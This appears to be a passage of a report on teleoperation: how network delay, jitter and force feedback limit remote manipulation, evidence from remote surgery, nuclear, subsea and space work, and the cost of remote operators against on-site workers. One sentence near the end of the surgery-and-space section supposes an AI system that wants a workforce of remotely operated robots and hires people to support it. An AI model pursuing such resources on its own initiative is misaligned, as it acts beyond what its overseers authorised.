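Delayed video slows the operator down, but delayed force feedback can also make the robot shake. Suppose the robot presses on a springy surface and a motorised handle reproduces the force at the operator's hand. The force she feels is from a moment earlier, so it is too weak as she pushes in and too strong as she pulls back. The handle therefore pushes her out harder than it resisted her on the way in, and she overshoots. The robot leaves the surface and hits it again, and the vibration can keep growing.

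A simplified case shows how much energy the delay adds. If the surface has stiffness $k$, the round-trip delay is $\tau$, and the hand moves back and forth by a distance $X$ at angular frequency $\omega$, the extra energy in each cycle is

$$E = \pi k X^2 \sin(\omega\tau).$$

A real spring would add no energy. Damping can absorb the surplus, but the handle may need a damping coefficient as high as $k\tau$, the stiffness times the delay. With a fairly soft surface of 1,000 newtons per metre and the 148 milliseconds from the Tokyo example, moving the handle at 10 centimetres a second would take about 15 newtons, the force needed to hold up 1.5 kilograms. The operator would get tired, and the drag would hide the light touches that force feedback is meant to convey.

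Robert Anderson and Mark Spong found a better solution in 1989. They designed the link to be passive, which means that it can never give out more energy than people and machines have put into it. Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed this approach in 1991 using wave variables. Instead of sending velocity $\dot{x}$ and force $F$ separately, the computers at each end send mixtures of the two,

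$$u = \frac{z\dot{x} + F}{\sqrt{2z}}, \qquad v = \frac{z\dot{x} - F}{\sqrt{2z}},$$

with $u$ going to the robot and $v$ coming back. The designer chooses the constant $z$. The power entering the link is $F\dot{x} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 - v^2)$, so each wave carries its own energy. A constant delay makes the waves late without making them larger, and the link can't produce energy of its own.

The drawback is that contact feels softer. With a one-way delay $d$, the link behaves roughly like a spring of stiffness $z/d$ attached to a mass of $zd$. Doubling the delay halves the stiffness, so a steel plate may feel like rubber. Increasing $z$ makes contact feel harder, but it also makes the handle feel heavier when the robot isn't touching anything.

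This guarantee assumes that the delay stays constant. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, warns that computer networks vary the delay and lose data, either of which can easily destabilise force feedback. *Development of a force reflecting manual controller prototype for teleoperation* describes one countermeasure, which is to multiply the waves by a gain that changes with the delay. When the delay is growing, the gain has to shrink the waves, so the operator feels less as the connection gets worse.

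Another approach is to make the network delay more consistent. Computer Weekly's *Docomo, Keio University claim 5G robot teleoperation first* describes force feedback over a commercial 5G network in Japan. Normally a phone or robot has to request a transmission slot from the base station, and the wait depends on how many other devices are doing the same. The mobile operator NTT Docomo reserved slots for the robot in advance, which removes much of the variation in delay from the radio link, but a company in Manila would still depend on the rest of the route.

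### Bandwidth, jitter and dropouts

Most of the data travels from the robot to the operator. Lv and colleagues sent three video streams, one from the robot's head and two from its wrists, at a total of 16 megabits a second, or 46 with sharper pictures. The messages that carry the operator's movements to the robot take less than a kilobyte each, or up to about 2.5 kilobytes if they include every finger joint. At 100 messages a second, that is at most about 2 megabits a second. Many home and mobile connections have fast downloads but slow uploads, so a robot in somebody's house could run short of upload bandwidth even if its owner can stream films without trouble.

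Sharper pictures also take longer to process. The three sharper streams raised the typical glass-to-glass delay from 66 to 88 milliseconds. A stereo image 8,192 pixels wide, sent at 80 megabits a second from a different computer, took 280 milliseconds. The extra 214 milliseconds over the simplest setup is longer than the 200 milliseconds light takes to travel through fibre halfway round the world and back.

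Transmitting touch takes very little bandwidth, but delivering every update on time is hard. Force feedback systems commonly send about 1,000 updates a second, and a force in three directions fits into 12 bytes. Even with the addressing that each packet needs, the total is a few hundred kilobits a second.

Network delay is rarely constant. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), a command and its acknowledgement typically took 9 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 36. This variation, called jitter, makes it harder for operators to learn how far ahead to think. Software can smooth it out by holding early packets until the late ones arrive, but then every packet takes almost as long as the late ones.

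In simulated tests, *TEAR* (2026) found that delay mainly made successful attempts take longer, while severe packet loss made more attempts fail. Moderate loss did little harm. When commands are lost, the robot can end up acting on old ones. Compressed video saves bandwidth by storing mostly what changed since the previous image, so if one image is lost, the following ones may be useless until the robot sends a complete image. Systems can send complete images more often, but these are larger and use more bandwidth.

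### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for delay is to slow down. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car with a camera delay of about 200 milliseconds travels about 1.7 metres before the remote driver sees each image. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes its system as safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. But a slower robot does less work in an hour, and some tasks can't be slowed down.

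A predictive display hides part of the delay by showing the operator where the robot should be by now. Her computer moves a model of the arm as soon as she moves, often drawn as a transparent outline over the late video. *Vision in Action* (2025) applies a related method to the camera. When the operator turns her head, her computer redraws the scene from the new angle in under 7 milliseconds, and the robot's neck follows more slowly. These methods can show only what the computer can calculate, so they can't show a bottle that has started to slip or a customer who has walked into view since the last image arrived.

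With shared control, software on the robot makes the fastest decisions. It can guide the gripper over the last few centimetres to a bottle, for example, without having to wait for a network round trip before each correction. *TEAR* keeps a trained policy ready on the robot for when the connection is poor. But operators are there for the cases the policy can't handle, so it can't fill in for them on those cases when the connection is poor.

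The operator can also send goals, such as "put this bottle there", and let the robot plan the movements. She then waits once per goal instead of once per correction. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) used a similar method on an industrial arm with an average round-trip delay of 563 milliseconds. The operator recorded positions one at a time and checked them on a virtual copy before the real arm moved. The method worked for programming the arm, but she couldn't correct a tool as it touched a surface.

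If the connection fails altogether, the robot needs a safe way to stop. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) describes a test system that checks how old each image is and brakes if usable images stop arriving. But a delay can be dangerous even when it is too short to trigger braking. In the paper's simulations of an automatic driver at 30 kilometres an hour, the car completed every route with a one-way video delay of 150 milliseconds, but fewer than half with a delay of 225 milliseconds. Its steering kept correcting for a position it had already left. A person might have slowed down or thought ahead, so these results don't apply directly to human drivers.

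Stopping is safer for some machines than for others. An arm above a shelf can hold still for minutes, but a humanoid in mid-step will fall over if its motors freeze, and a stationary car may block an ambulance. Machines like these need to be able to reach a safe position on their own.

### Which tasks tolerate which delay

Long-distance tests of simple handling are encouraging but few. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people in Canada, most with little experience of robots, to move a bottle 40 centimetres. The success rate was 96% with a robot in the same room, which they watched on a screen, and 75% with a robot in Japan, 10,000 kilometres away. The video ran over Microsoft Teams. The robots, bottles and grips also differed, so distance may explain only part of the gap. A researcher stood by each robot with an emergency stop, an expense that a company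 hiring cheap remote labour would want to avoid.

The robot maker Dobot has demonstrated a harder task, though not over a longer distance. According to VietTimes' *Robot hình người Dobot của nhà sản xuất Trung Quốc nấu ăn*, an engineer in Guangdong used a humanoid in Shandong, 1,800 kilometres away, to cook a steak and sprinkle salt on it with the robot's fingers. The account is based on a four-minute company video, which doesn't show how many attempts it took.

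Humanoid developers more often publish delays from short-range tests. *Teleopit* (2026) measured 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, depending on which part of the system was responding. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, claims 80 to 100 milliseconds for copying an operator's whole body, but UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* notes that the company hasn't explained how it calculated this. An employer has to add the long-distance network delay to these figures. The 54-millisecond humanoid that could return ping-pong balls would have a delay of at least 166 milliseconds between Manila and San Francisco, and would miss many of them. A short delay doesn't guarantee skill. The miniature humanoid in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a motion delay of 220 milliseconds and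 moved only two of six blocks to the right place in ten minutes, which seems too slow for delay to be the only cause.

Some delicate work tolerates much longer delays. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire to its target in every attempt but one, which failed because the robot malfunctioned. In the slowest conditions, commands took up to 392 milliseconds and video up to 522. The wire stays where it is while the operator waits. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* put the limit on delay at 1.5 to 2 seconds for a path-following task designed to resemble surgery. Beyond 1.5 seconds, people switched to alternating between moving and pausing. When they had to keep pace instead, their accuracy fell and some couldn't finish.

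The ranges below are approximate, and they assume a steady connection and a capable robot.

| Round-trip delay | What an operator can do directly | What needs software on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 ms | Return a ball, balance an object | Reactions faster than a person's |
| 100–250 ms | Pick up and stack things that stay still, somewhat slowly | Catching, balancing, quick recovery from a slip |
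| 250 ms–1 s | Place objects carefully, steer a guidewire | Guiding a tool along a hard surface |
| 1–2 s | Simple placement by move-and-wait | Following a path at a set pace |
| Over 2 s | Occasional precise moves, at a large cost in time | Nearly all movement; the operator sets goals |

The equipment in the Tokyo example accounts for 118 of the 148 milliseconds of delay, regardless of distance. An employer who needs to keep the delay under 150 milliseconds can therefore use about 3,200 kilometres of cable, which limits hiring to nearby countries. A limit of 250 milliseconds allows 13,200 kilometres. The longer delay is acceptable for picking up a fallen can that has stopped moving, so the employer can look for operators for that job across much of the world.

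## What surgery, nuclear, subsea and space work show about remote hands

People have done much harder work through robots than picking up a fallen can in Tokyo from Manila. Surgeons have removed prostates from patients on other continents, and astronauts in orbit have put pegs into tight holes on the ground. These cases are the best evidence that people can do skilled handwork from a distance. They also needed a lot of help at the robot's end, which matters to an employer who hopes remote operators will be cheap.

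### The first remote operations

In September 2001, surgeons in Manhattan removed the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. *Transcontinental Robot-Assisted Remote Telesurgery* (Marescaux, Leroy and colleagues, 2002) reports a constant delay of 155 milliseconds over a round trip of more than 14,000 kilometres. The operation took 54 minutes, including about ten spent changing instruments, and the patient recovered without complications.

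The surgeons in New York did the delicate part, separating the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue and cutting the gallbladder free. A team in Strasbourg did nearly everything else. They inflated the abdomen, positioned the robot's arms, made the openings for the instruments, held organs out of the way, applied the clips, removed the gallbladder and closed the wounds.

France Telecom reserved 10 megabits a second on a fibre network, with an identical line as backup. Few hospitals had such a connection, so the surgeons worked from a telecoms building. Marescaux and colleagues put the price of such a line at $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the robot cost about $1 million.

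In February 2003 Mehran Anvari, a surgeon in Hamilton, Ontario, started a regular remote surgery service for a hospital in North Bay, 400 kilometres away. *Establishment of the World's First Telerobotic Remote Surgical Service* (Anvari, McKinley and Stein, 2005) describes its first 21 operations, which included bowel surgery and hernia repairs. The delay was 135 to 140 milliseconds, almost as long as across the Atlantic. Only 14 milliseconds of that came from the network, and the rest came from compressing and decompressing the video. The service ran on a commercial network that also carried bank and government traffic, but the surgeon's signals had priority. When the connection faltered during one operation, he switched to a backup line in less than a second.

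In North Bay, a local surgeon set up the robot and shared the operating, and a technician attended every case. In half of the 13 operations to treat acid reflux, the local surgeon did most of the cutting and stitching while Anvari assisted. In one bowel operation, the team put the robot's arms on the other side of the patient, and the arms' movements on the screen no longer matched Anvari's hand movements. The local surgeon finished that operation with Anvari's advice. The robot's gripper also tore the outer layer of the bowel in two patients, though both tears were in sections that the surgeons later removed.

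Anvari and colleagues had operations booked every week and planned to connect 32 rural communities within three years. But *Remote telepresence surgery* (Anvari, 2007) reports a total of only 22 operations, one more than the first report. The robot's manufacturer had merged with a competitor, which dropped the model. The service may also have become less necessary, because one of its aims was to teach the local surgeon to do these operations.

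### How much delay a surgeon can tolerate

Marescaux's team estimated that surgeons could operate safely with delays of up to about 300 milliseconds. Simulator studies mostly agree. *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*, a review, describes one in which 16 medical students practised cutting and stitching with delays of up to a second, then rated their own performance. The researchers concluded that delays under 200 milliseconds were ideal and 300 was suitable. They judged that surgery might be acceptable at 400 to 500 milliseconds, that only simple, low-risk procedures were acceptable at 600 to 700, and that surgery became very difficult beyond 800. Students' self-ratings are a poor guide to what is safe for a patient. *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* cites another laboratory study that set the limit at 250 milliseconds.

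Measured task times rise steadily with delay, with no obvious sudden jump. In a remote stitching task in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, people took 343 seconds with a delay of 5 milliseconds and 405 seconds, or 18% longer, with a delay of 300. They took 51% longer at 600 milliseconds and about twice as long at 900. A predictive display shortened the task by only 4% at 300 milliseconds and 10% at 900.

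### A randomised trial in China

For more than twenty years, the evidence from patients was case reports and small series without a comparison group. Hospitals choose suitable patients for remote surgery and are more likely to publish the successes. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial, which is therefore much stronger evidence.

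The researchers assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery, 36 to each. Each patient needed a cancerous prostate or a kidney tumour removed. Remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and the average round-trip network delay was 20 to 48 milliseconds, depending on the route. The surgeons saw a longer delay, because those figures exclude the camera and display. An operation counted as a success if it went according to plan, injured no major blood vessel or neighbouring organ, and was neither postponed for technical reasons nor switched to another method. It would have counted as a failure if the local surgeon had taken over the robot.

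All 32 remote operations succeeded without anyone having to take over. Of the 31 local operations, 30 succeeded and the other was postponed after equipment crushed one of the robot's cables. Nine patients had withdrawn before surgery, mostly because they didn't trust Chinese-made robots or remote surgery, and the main analysis used estimated outcomes for them. In that analysis, the estimated success rate was 2 percentage points higher for remote surgery, with a 95% credible interval from 3 points lower to 15 points higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 10 points lower.

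Remote operations took a median of 152 minutes, compared with 135 for local ones, but in a trial this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Blood loss and recovery were also similar.

The trial was too small to rule out rare disasters. With no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9%. The surgical teams knew which operations were remote and judged success themselves, and employees of the robot's manufacturer co-wrote the paper. Still, the result is good evidence that a good surgeon loses little skill over a fast connection.

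The remote operations in the trial took a lot of support. Every remote surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. A local surgeon had a second console in the operating room. Two telecoms companies provided dedicated lines, which engineers tested before each operation. Separate teams planned the operations, monitored the system and followed up the patients.

### Operations between continents

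Surgeons have since gone back to operating over much longer distances. The table compares the main cases with the earlier ones.

| Link | Distance | Round-trip delay | Remote operations | Beside the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York–Strasbourg, 2001 | 6,200 km | 155 ms | 1 | Surgical team that did part of the operation |
| Hamilton–North Bay, from 2003 | 400 km | 135–140 ms | 22 | Surgeon who shared the work, technician |
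| Five Chinese cities, 2023–24 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms (network only) | 32 | Surgeon with a second console |
| Shanghai–Kuwait, 2024–25 | 6,935 km | 167 ms | 5 | Surgeon with a second console, spare robot |
| Florida–Angola, from 2025 | Over 11,000 km | – | Nearly 12 | Surgical team |
| Kuwait–Brazil, 2025 | 12,035 km | 199 ms | 2 | Surgical team |
| London–Gibraltar, 2026 | About 2,400 km | 48 or 60 ms | 1 | Two urological surgeons |

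*The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail about an intercontinental link. The surgeon was in Shanghai and the patients were in Kuwait. The signal travelled about 28,000 kilometres there and back, which takes light 140 milliseconds in fibre, so distance accounted for most of the delay. During the first operation, the delay rose above 300 milliseconds a few times, for a second or two, and the system switched to a backup connection. All five operations began at seven in the morning in Kuwait, when the network was quiet.

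The team had written conditions for when the local surgeon should take control, including a lost connection, a delay of more than 300 milliseconds lasting over five minutes, a suspected cyberattack and unstable blood pressure in the patient. He could take over the robot within seconds. If the robot failed, he could use another one or operate by hand, but he never had to do any of this.

The longest-distance remote operations on record were two hernia repairs between Kuwait and Brazil, one in each direction. Guinness World Records' *Longest distance between patient and surgeon* gives an average delay of 199 milliseconds, which is within the ideal range from the simulator studies. The London surgeon who removed a prostate in Gibraltar worked with a delay of 48 milliseconds according to Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away*, or 60 according to Thubron's *London doctor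 carries out remote robot surgery on cancer patient*.

The type of connection can matter more than its length. *Telesurgery in prostate cancer*, a review, includes a prostate operation over a 5G link of only 52 kilometres. The patient had no complications. The delay averaged 140 milliseconds and peaked at 464, which was nearly as long as when a surgeon in Shanghai operated on a patient in Kuwait.

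In June 2025, the Florida surgeon Vipul Patel remotely removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. The signals between him and the robot went through Miami and Brazil, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Leads Groundbreaking Prostatectomy on Patient 7,000 Miles Away* (2025). In October 2026, he did the first such operation between two American hospitals, 35 miles apart. Even at that distance, a qualified surgeon stayed in the room with the patient, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026).

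So remote surgery still uses two surgeons where one would do, and it makes sense when the remote surgeon can do something the local one can't. A patient in Gibraltar avoids weeks in London, and a hospital in Angola gets a prostate specialist for a morning. An employer who wants to replace an on-site worker with a cheaper person elsewhere gains nothing if the on-site worker still has to be there.

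### Nuclear work: short distances and redesigned parts

Modern teleoperation began in the late 1940s, when Raymond Goertz and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built pairs of mechanically linked arms for handling radioactive materials. The operator stood behind a thick shielding wall and looked through a window. When she moved one arm, metal tapes and linkages moved the arm on the other side in the same way. The linkage worked in both directions, so she could feel when the far gripper touched something. By 1954 Goertz had an electric version in which motors and wires replaced the linkage and reproduced the forces at the operator's hand.

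These arms had almost no delay, and the operator was only a few metres from her work. Nuclear laboratories still use later versions of them every day. The arms are good evidence that people can do fine work through a machine, but they provide little evidence about whether people can do it from far away.

Remote operators could do much more at the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor near Oxford. The inside became too radioactive for people to work there freely, so engineers sent in a two-armed robot called MASCOT on a long jointed boom. Operators in a control room at the site moved its arms and felt the contact forces. In 1998 they replaced the exhaust structure at the bottom of the reactor. Between 2009 and 2011 they used the robot to do most of the relining of the reactor with thousands of beryllium and tungsten tiles.

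JET's engineers had changed the job to suit the robot. They added guide pins that steered parts into place, used bolts that couldn't fall out, and built special tools for work that a technician would do with an ordinary spanner. Operators rehearsed in a full-size copy of the reactor. Each pair of robot arms therefore needed many people, including designers, toolmakers, and colleagues who moved the boom and cameras during a shift. This was worth the money because the alternative was to leave a very expensive reactor idle.

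Fukushima shows how difficult remote work can be at a site that wasn't designed for robots. Three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011 and contain an estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel mixed with metal and concrete. TEPCO, the plant's owner, spent years on a 22-metre robot arm but repeatedly postponed using it. For the first retrieval, the company chose a simpler device that uses a telescopic rod to push a gripper through an existing opening, then lowers the gripper on a cable.

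The first attempt, in August 2024, stopped because the pipes that push the rod were in the wrong order. Workers had to arrange them by hand near the reactor, in heavy protective clothing and with strict limits on their time there. Cameras on the device later failed and had to be replaced. TEPCO retrieved about 0.7 grams of debris in November 2024 and another 0.2 grams in April 2025. Most of the time went on getting the device into place and keeping it working. Network delay was not the problem, because the operators were at the same plant.

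### Subsea work: pilots move ashore

A remotely operated vehicle, or ROV, is an underwater robot on a cable. Oil and gas companies use ROVs to inspect pipelines, turn valves and connect equipment at depths that are dangerous or impossible for divers. The pilots have traditionally worked on a ship or platform above, but since the late 2010s some companies have moved them ashore. The American contractor Oceaneering has a control centre in Stavanger, and the Norwegian contractor IKM Subsea has piloted a vehicle at the Snorre B platform from the town of Bryne.

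The distance is usually a few hundred kilometres. A fibre cable to a platform adds only milliseconds of delay. For a ship, the delay depends on whether the link uses a geostationary or low-orbit satellite.

Offshore staff are expensive, so moving even a few of them ashore saves a lot. A vehicle that works around the clock commonly needs about six people offshore, in two shifts of three. If the pilots work ashore, two or three technicians may be enough. The company pays for fewer helicopter flights and beds, and a pilot can work for several ships instead of waiting on one for the weather to improve. But somebody offshore still has to launch the vehicle, recover it and fix its hydraulics. IKM's vehicle can stay on the seabed for months, which reduces this work. Reach Subsea, another Norwegian company, has built uncrewed 24-metre vessels that carry an ROV, but if something jams, it has to send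 people out on another ship.

Software automatically keeps the vehicle at a fixed depth and heading, holds it still in a current, and can follow a pipeline or return to a dock. A pilot ashore can lose the connection for a few seconds without the vehicle drifting into a wellhead. People still control most of the work done with the arms. That work is easier because the industry has standardised the handles and sockets on underwater equipment, so the same tool fits valves from different manufacturers.

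Subsea companies have therefore reduced the number of people at the worksite, which surgeons haven't. They did it in Norway, where wages are high, without moving the pilots to a low-wage country. As at Rio Tinto's mines, the saving comes mainly from moving people away from worksites where it is expensive to keep them.

### Space: commands instead of movements

Space has the longest delays of the four fields. In 1998 and 1999 Japanese engineers at Tsukuba controlled a two-metre arm on ETS-VII, an experimental satellite. Signals went through an American relay satellite and several ground stations, and the round trip took five to seven seconds. The arm put pegs into holes, exchanged equipment and assembled a small truss. For most of these tasks the operators sent short commands and let the arm adjust its own contact forces. In tests of direct force feedback with a delay of about seven seconds,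 operators completed simple contact tasks, but only by moving very slowly.

Controllers in Houston and near Montreal now do much of the robot arm work on the International Space Station. They write a sequence of movements, test it in a simulation, send part of it and watch the result before sending more. This is slow, but it saves the astronauts' time, which is worth far more than the controllers'. In 2012 and 2013 controllers used Dextre, the station's two-handed robot, to practise refuelling a satellite. It used tools made for the experiment to cut thin wires and unscrew caps on a test module.

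The European Space Agency has tested the opposite arrangement, in which an astronaut controls a robot on the ground. This imitates how a crew in orbit around Mars might use robots on its surface. In September 2015, as part of the METERON programme, the astronaut Andreas Mogensen drove a rover in the Netherlands from the International Space Station. He used its arm to put a metal peg into a hole with a gap of about a sixth of a millimetre. The signals went through geostationary satellites, with a delay of nearly a second. His first attempt took 45 minutes and his second took ten.

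Mogensen could feel the contact forces, and the arm was deliberately soft, giving way when the peg touched the side of the hole, so he could search for the hole despite the delay. His improvement between attempts suggests that he spent much of the first 45 minutes getting used to the rover, but two attempts by one astronaut can't show how quickly other people would learn.

Later tests gave the robots more to do themselves. In Surface Avatar, which began in 2022, astronauts on the station commanded several robots at a German Aerospace Center site near Munich. They could choose a task, such as picking up a sample tube, from a menu and take direct control when the robot couldn't complete it. This is close to the mix of remote assistance and teleoperation that a company would want for shop robots, but engineers beside the robots had prepared the site and could intervene.

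In February 2024 surgeons in Nebraska used spaceMIRA, a surgical robot weighing about a kilogram, to cut rubber bands that stood in for tissue on the International Space Station. An astronaut had installed the robot. The surgeons cut accurately despite a delay of between half and three-quarters of a second, but rubber bands don't bleed or move, so the test shows only that controlled cutting is possible at this delay.

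### What transfers to cheap remote labour

The surgical evidence suggests that distance alone needn't prevent skilled manual work. If a specialist can remove a prostate with a delay of 167 milliseconds, an operator in Manila should be able to pick up a bottle in Tokyo with a similar delay. She needs much less precision, and a mistake only wastes a drink. But her robot is worse than a surgical robot, which holds its instruments steady, scales down the surgeon's movements, and works in a small, well-lit space without having to walk around.

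How well ordinary people would do is less clear, because most of the operators in these fields were already experts in the task before they did it remotely. The mostly inexperienced people in Canada who tried to move a bottle in Japan succeeded 75% of the time, which is encouraging for a first try but far too low for a job. No trial has compared cheaply trained operators with people on site, as the Chinese trial did with surgeons.

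Preparing the worksite for robots transfers well to other work if many sites are alike. JET's engineers designed parts for one reactor, but a standard valve handle can be used across a whole industry. Telexistence can use the same shelf in thousands of shops, so even an expensive design may add little to the cost per shop. Households and building sites don't allow this saving because each one is different.

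Dedicated connections are harder to justify. At the 2002 price, reserving a line between New York and Strasbourg for a year would cost as much as paying 26 to 67 of today's Manila operators. Connections have become much cheaper since then. Employers can save the most on them in work where a robot can safely pause if its link fails.

The cost of on-site help depends on how many robots share it. A Manila operator earns perhaps $1.50 an hour, and Tokyo's minimum wage is about $8. If every robot in Tokyo needed its own attendant, the operator and attendant together would cost more than a worker who did the task by hand. If one attendant looked after 20 robots, he would add about 40 cents an hour to the cost of each. A standby surgeon can't be shared like this, because a bleeding patient can't wait for him to arrive from another hospital. But a shop assistant is already in the building and can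 free a jammed robot arm between customers.

An AI system that wanted a workforce of remotely operated robots would likewise need to hire people on site as well as operators abroad. The people on site would unpack the machines, load materials, replace broken parts and restart whatever had stopped. Much can depend on them, as it did at Fukushima when workers mixed up the pipes.

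## How fast and how well remote operators work compared with people on site

A remote operator in Manila paid $1.50 an hour costs less than a fifth as much as a Tokyo shop worker on the $8 minimum wage. That saving disappears if the operator takes more than about five times as long to do the same task. In recent tests, people controlling robot arms and humanoids have often been slower than that.

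### From speed to cost

The time ratio is the time a task takes by teleoperation divided by the time it takes by hand. The success rate is the share of attempts that finish the task, and the damage rate counts drops, spills and collisions. Output per paid hour is the number of tasks an operator finishes in each hour she is paid for, including time lost to failures and breaks.

Suppose a task takes 12 seconds by hand, and an operator has a time ratio of 7 and a success rate of 90%. Each attempt takes her 84 seconds, so she finishes about 39 tasks an hour. The shop worker would finish 300. If she can retry after a failure, each finished task costs

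$$C = \frac{w\,r\,t}{p} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,f,$$

where $w$ is her wage, $r$ the time ratio, $t$ the time by hand, $p$ the success rate and $f$ the cost of clearing up a failure. Her time comes to 3.9 cents per finished task. If the shop worker spends a minute clearing up each failure, that adds another 1.5 cents. The total of 5.4 cents is twice the 2.7 cents it would cost to have him do the task himself.

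To break even at this success rate, she would need a time ratio of 2.1, or 4.8 if failures cost nothing to clear up. The robot and its connection cost extra. But the example assumes she controls one robot all the time, whereas the operators in Manila step in only when something goes wrong.

### How much slower operators are

Engineers have timed mechanical arms against bare hands since the early decades of nuclear work. A US Air Force laboratory found that one widely used arm, the Model 8, was 6 to 10 times slower than a hand. Another engineer objected that the testers had picked jobs the arm could do and left out the many it could never finish. The same objection applies to most later figures.

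In *Study of Modeling and Evaluation of Remote Manipulation Tasks with Force Feedback*, Hill (1979) timed two people on each device as they picked up an object and put it somewhere else. The task took 3.4 to 4.0 seconds by hand, 9.0 to 13.2 seconds with a cable-driven arm that let them feel contact, and 17.5 to 18.5 seconds with a motorised arm that did not.

Most recent comparisons come from researchers who want to record demonstrations. Many of them use a leader arm, a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot follows. ALOHA made this popular in 2023 with a low-cost two-armed system, and GELLO, from the same year, is a cheap leader arm whose joints match the robot's. With UMI, from 2024, a person records the task without a robot by doing it directly with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it. This makes recording faster, but it can't be used to do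 work remotely.

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several interfaces on ten tasks, including folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, and ran each task 40 times with each interface. One pass through all ten tasks took 137 seconds by hand and 1,465 seconds with a virtual-reality headset. The people in the hand and headset trials had at least three months' teleoperation experience, so inexperience doesn't explain the gap.

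Operators of humanoid robots also have to control walking. Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, tested a Unitree G1 on a working building site. A seated operator used a headset to control the robot's arms and pedals to make it walk. Carrying a hand tool about 4 metres to a bin took 72 seconds, compared with 4 for a person. Painting a sheet of paper with a roller took 149 seconds, compared with 47.

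Remote excavator drivers slow down less. *Factors Leading to Reduced Construction Productivity in Unmanned Construction* (Yamauchi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) tested four drivers who had 20 to 44 years' experience but had never driven remotely. They drove a 12-tonne excavator to a work point, moved a 100-kilogram object, put it back and returned. On average, the task took them 2.2 times as long remotely, using joysticks and screens, as it did in the cab.

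The table also includes *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), in which 16 people moved the kind of instrument surgeons use inside the eye.

| Task | Interface | People | Time ratio | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Cable-driven arm with feel | 2 | 3.0 | – | Hill |
| Pick and place | Motorised arm without feel | 2 | 4.9 | – | Hill |
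| Ten household tasks | Headset | 3 | 10.7 | 77% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Ten household tasks | Leader arm (GELLO) | – | 8.0 | 82% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Ten household tasks | Leader arm with force feedback | – | 7.2 | 90% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Carry a tool | Headset and pedals, humanoid | 2 | 18 | 100% | Ali Pour and colleagues |
| Paint with a roller | Headset and pedals, humanoid | 2 | 3.2 | 80% | Ali Pour and colleagues |
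| Move an eye instrument | Surgical robot | 16 | 3.0 | – | *A Controlled Comparison* |
| Move an object with an excavator | Joysticks and screens | 4 | 2.2 | – | Yamauchi and colleagues |

The ratio tends to be lower for tasks that people have to do slowly anyway. A painter can't move a roller much faster by hand, but anyone can carry a trowel across a room in a few seconds. The excavator drivers had a different advantage because they used the same machine in both conditions. They lost the cab's view and levers, while someone who switches to a robot's gripper also loses the use of her own hand.

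### NEO's household chores

When Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern tried 1X's NEO in October 2025, the remotely controlled humanoid took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). Stern wrote that it took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025). The operators used Quest 3 headsets, which are sold mainly for games, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

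A person might take 10 seconds to fetch the bottle and 15 to load the dishes. If those guesses are right, NEO took about 6 and 20 times as long, roughly in line with the laboratory results. One journalist's visit isn't enough to establish how fast NEO is on an ordinary day, or how much it has improved since.

In 2026 a San Francisco company called Gatsby had an operator in Mexico clean an American home using a humanoid robot, the Los Angeles Times reported. The article doesn't give the cleaning time. Gatsby's co-founder Aron Frishberg said precise hand and arm movements were still very hard.

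### Where the time goes

*Contribution to define a dexterity factor for manipulators* (1973) proposed dividing the slowdown into separate factors for the view, the arm, the operator's controls and so on. The slowdown can also vary widely between parts of a task. In Hill's timings, moving an object 25 centimetres took two and a half to three times as long with the mechanical arms as by hand. Closing the grip on it took 0.2 seconds by hand, about 3 seconds with the cable-driven arm and 5 to 7 seconds with the motorised one. The operator has to line up a gripper before closing it, whereas a hand adjusts to the object as it closes.

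People work more cautiously when they can't feel what they're handling. Draper's review of work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Human factors in telemanipulation*, reports that operators without force feedback resorted to move-and-wait, as people do when there is a long delay. But force feedback doesn't reliably make operators faster. In one experiment it reduced errors and the force on the parts without significantly shortening the task, and in another its time advantage disappeared with practice. Hill found that it halved the time for turning a knob or crank but hardly changed the time for inserting a peg.

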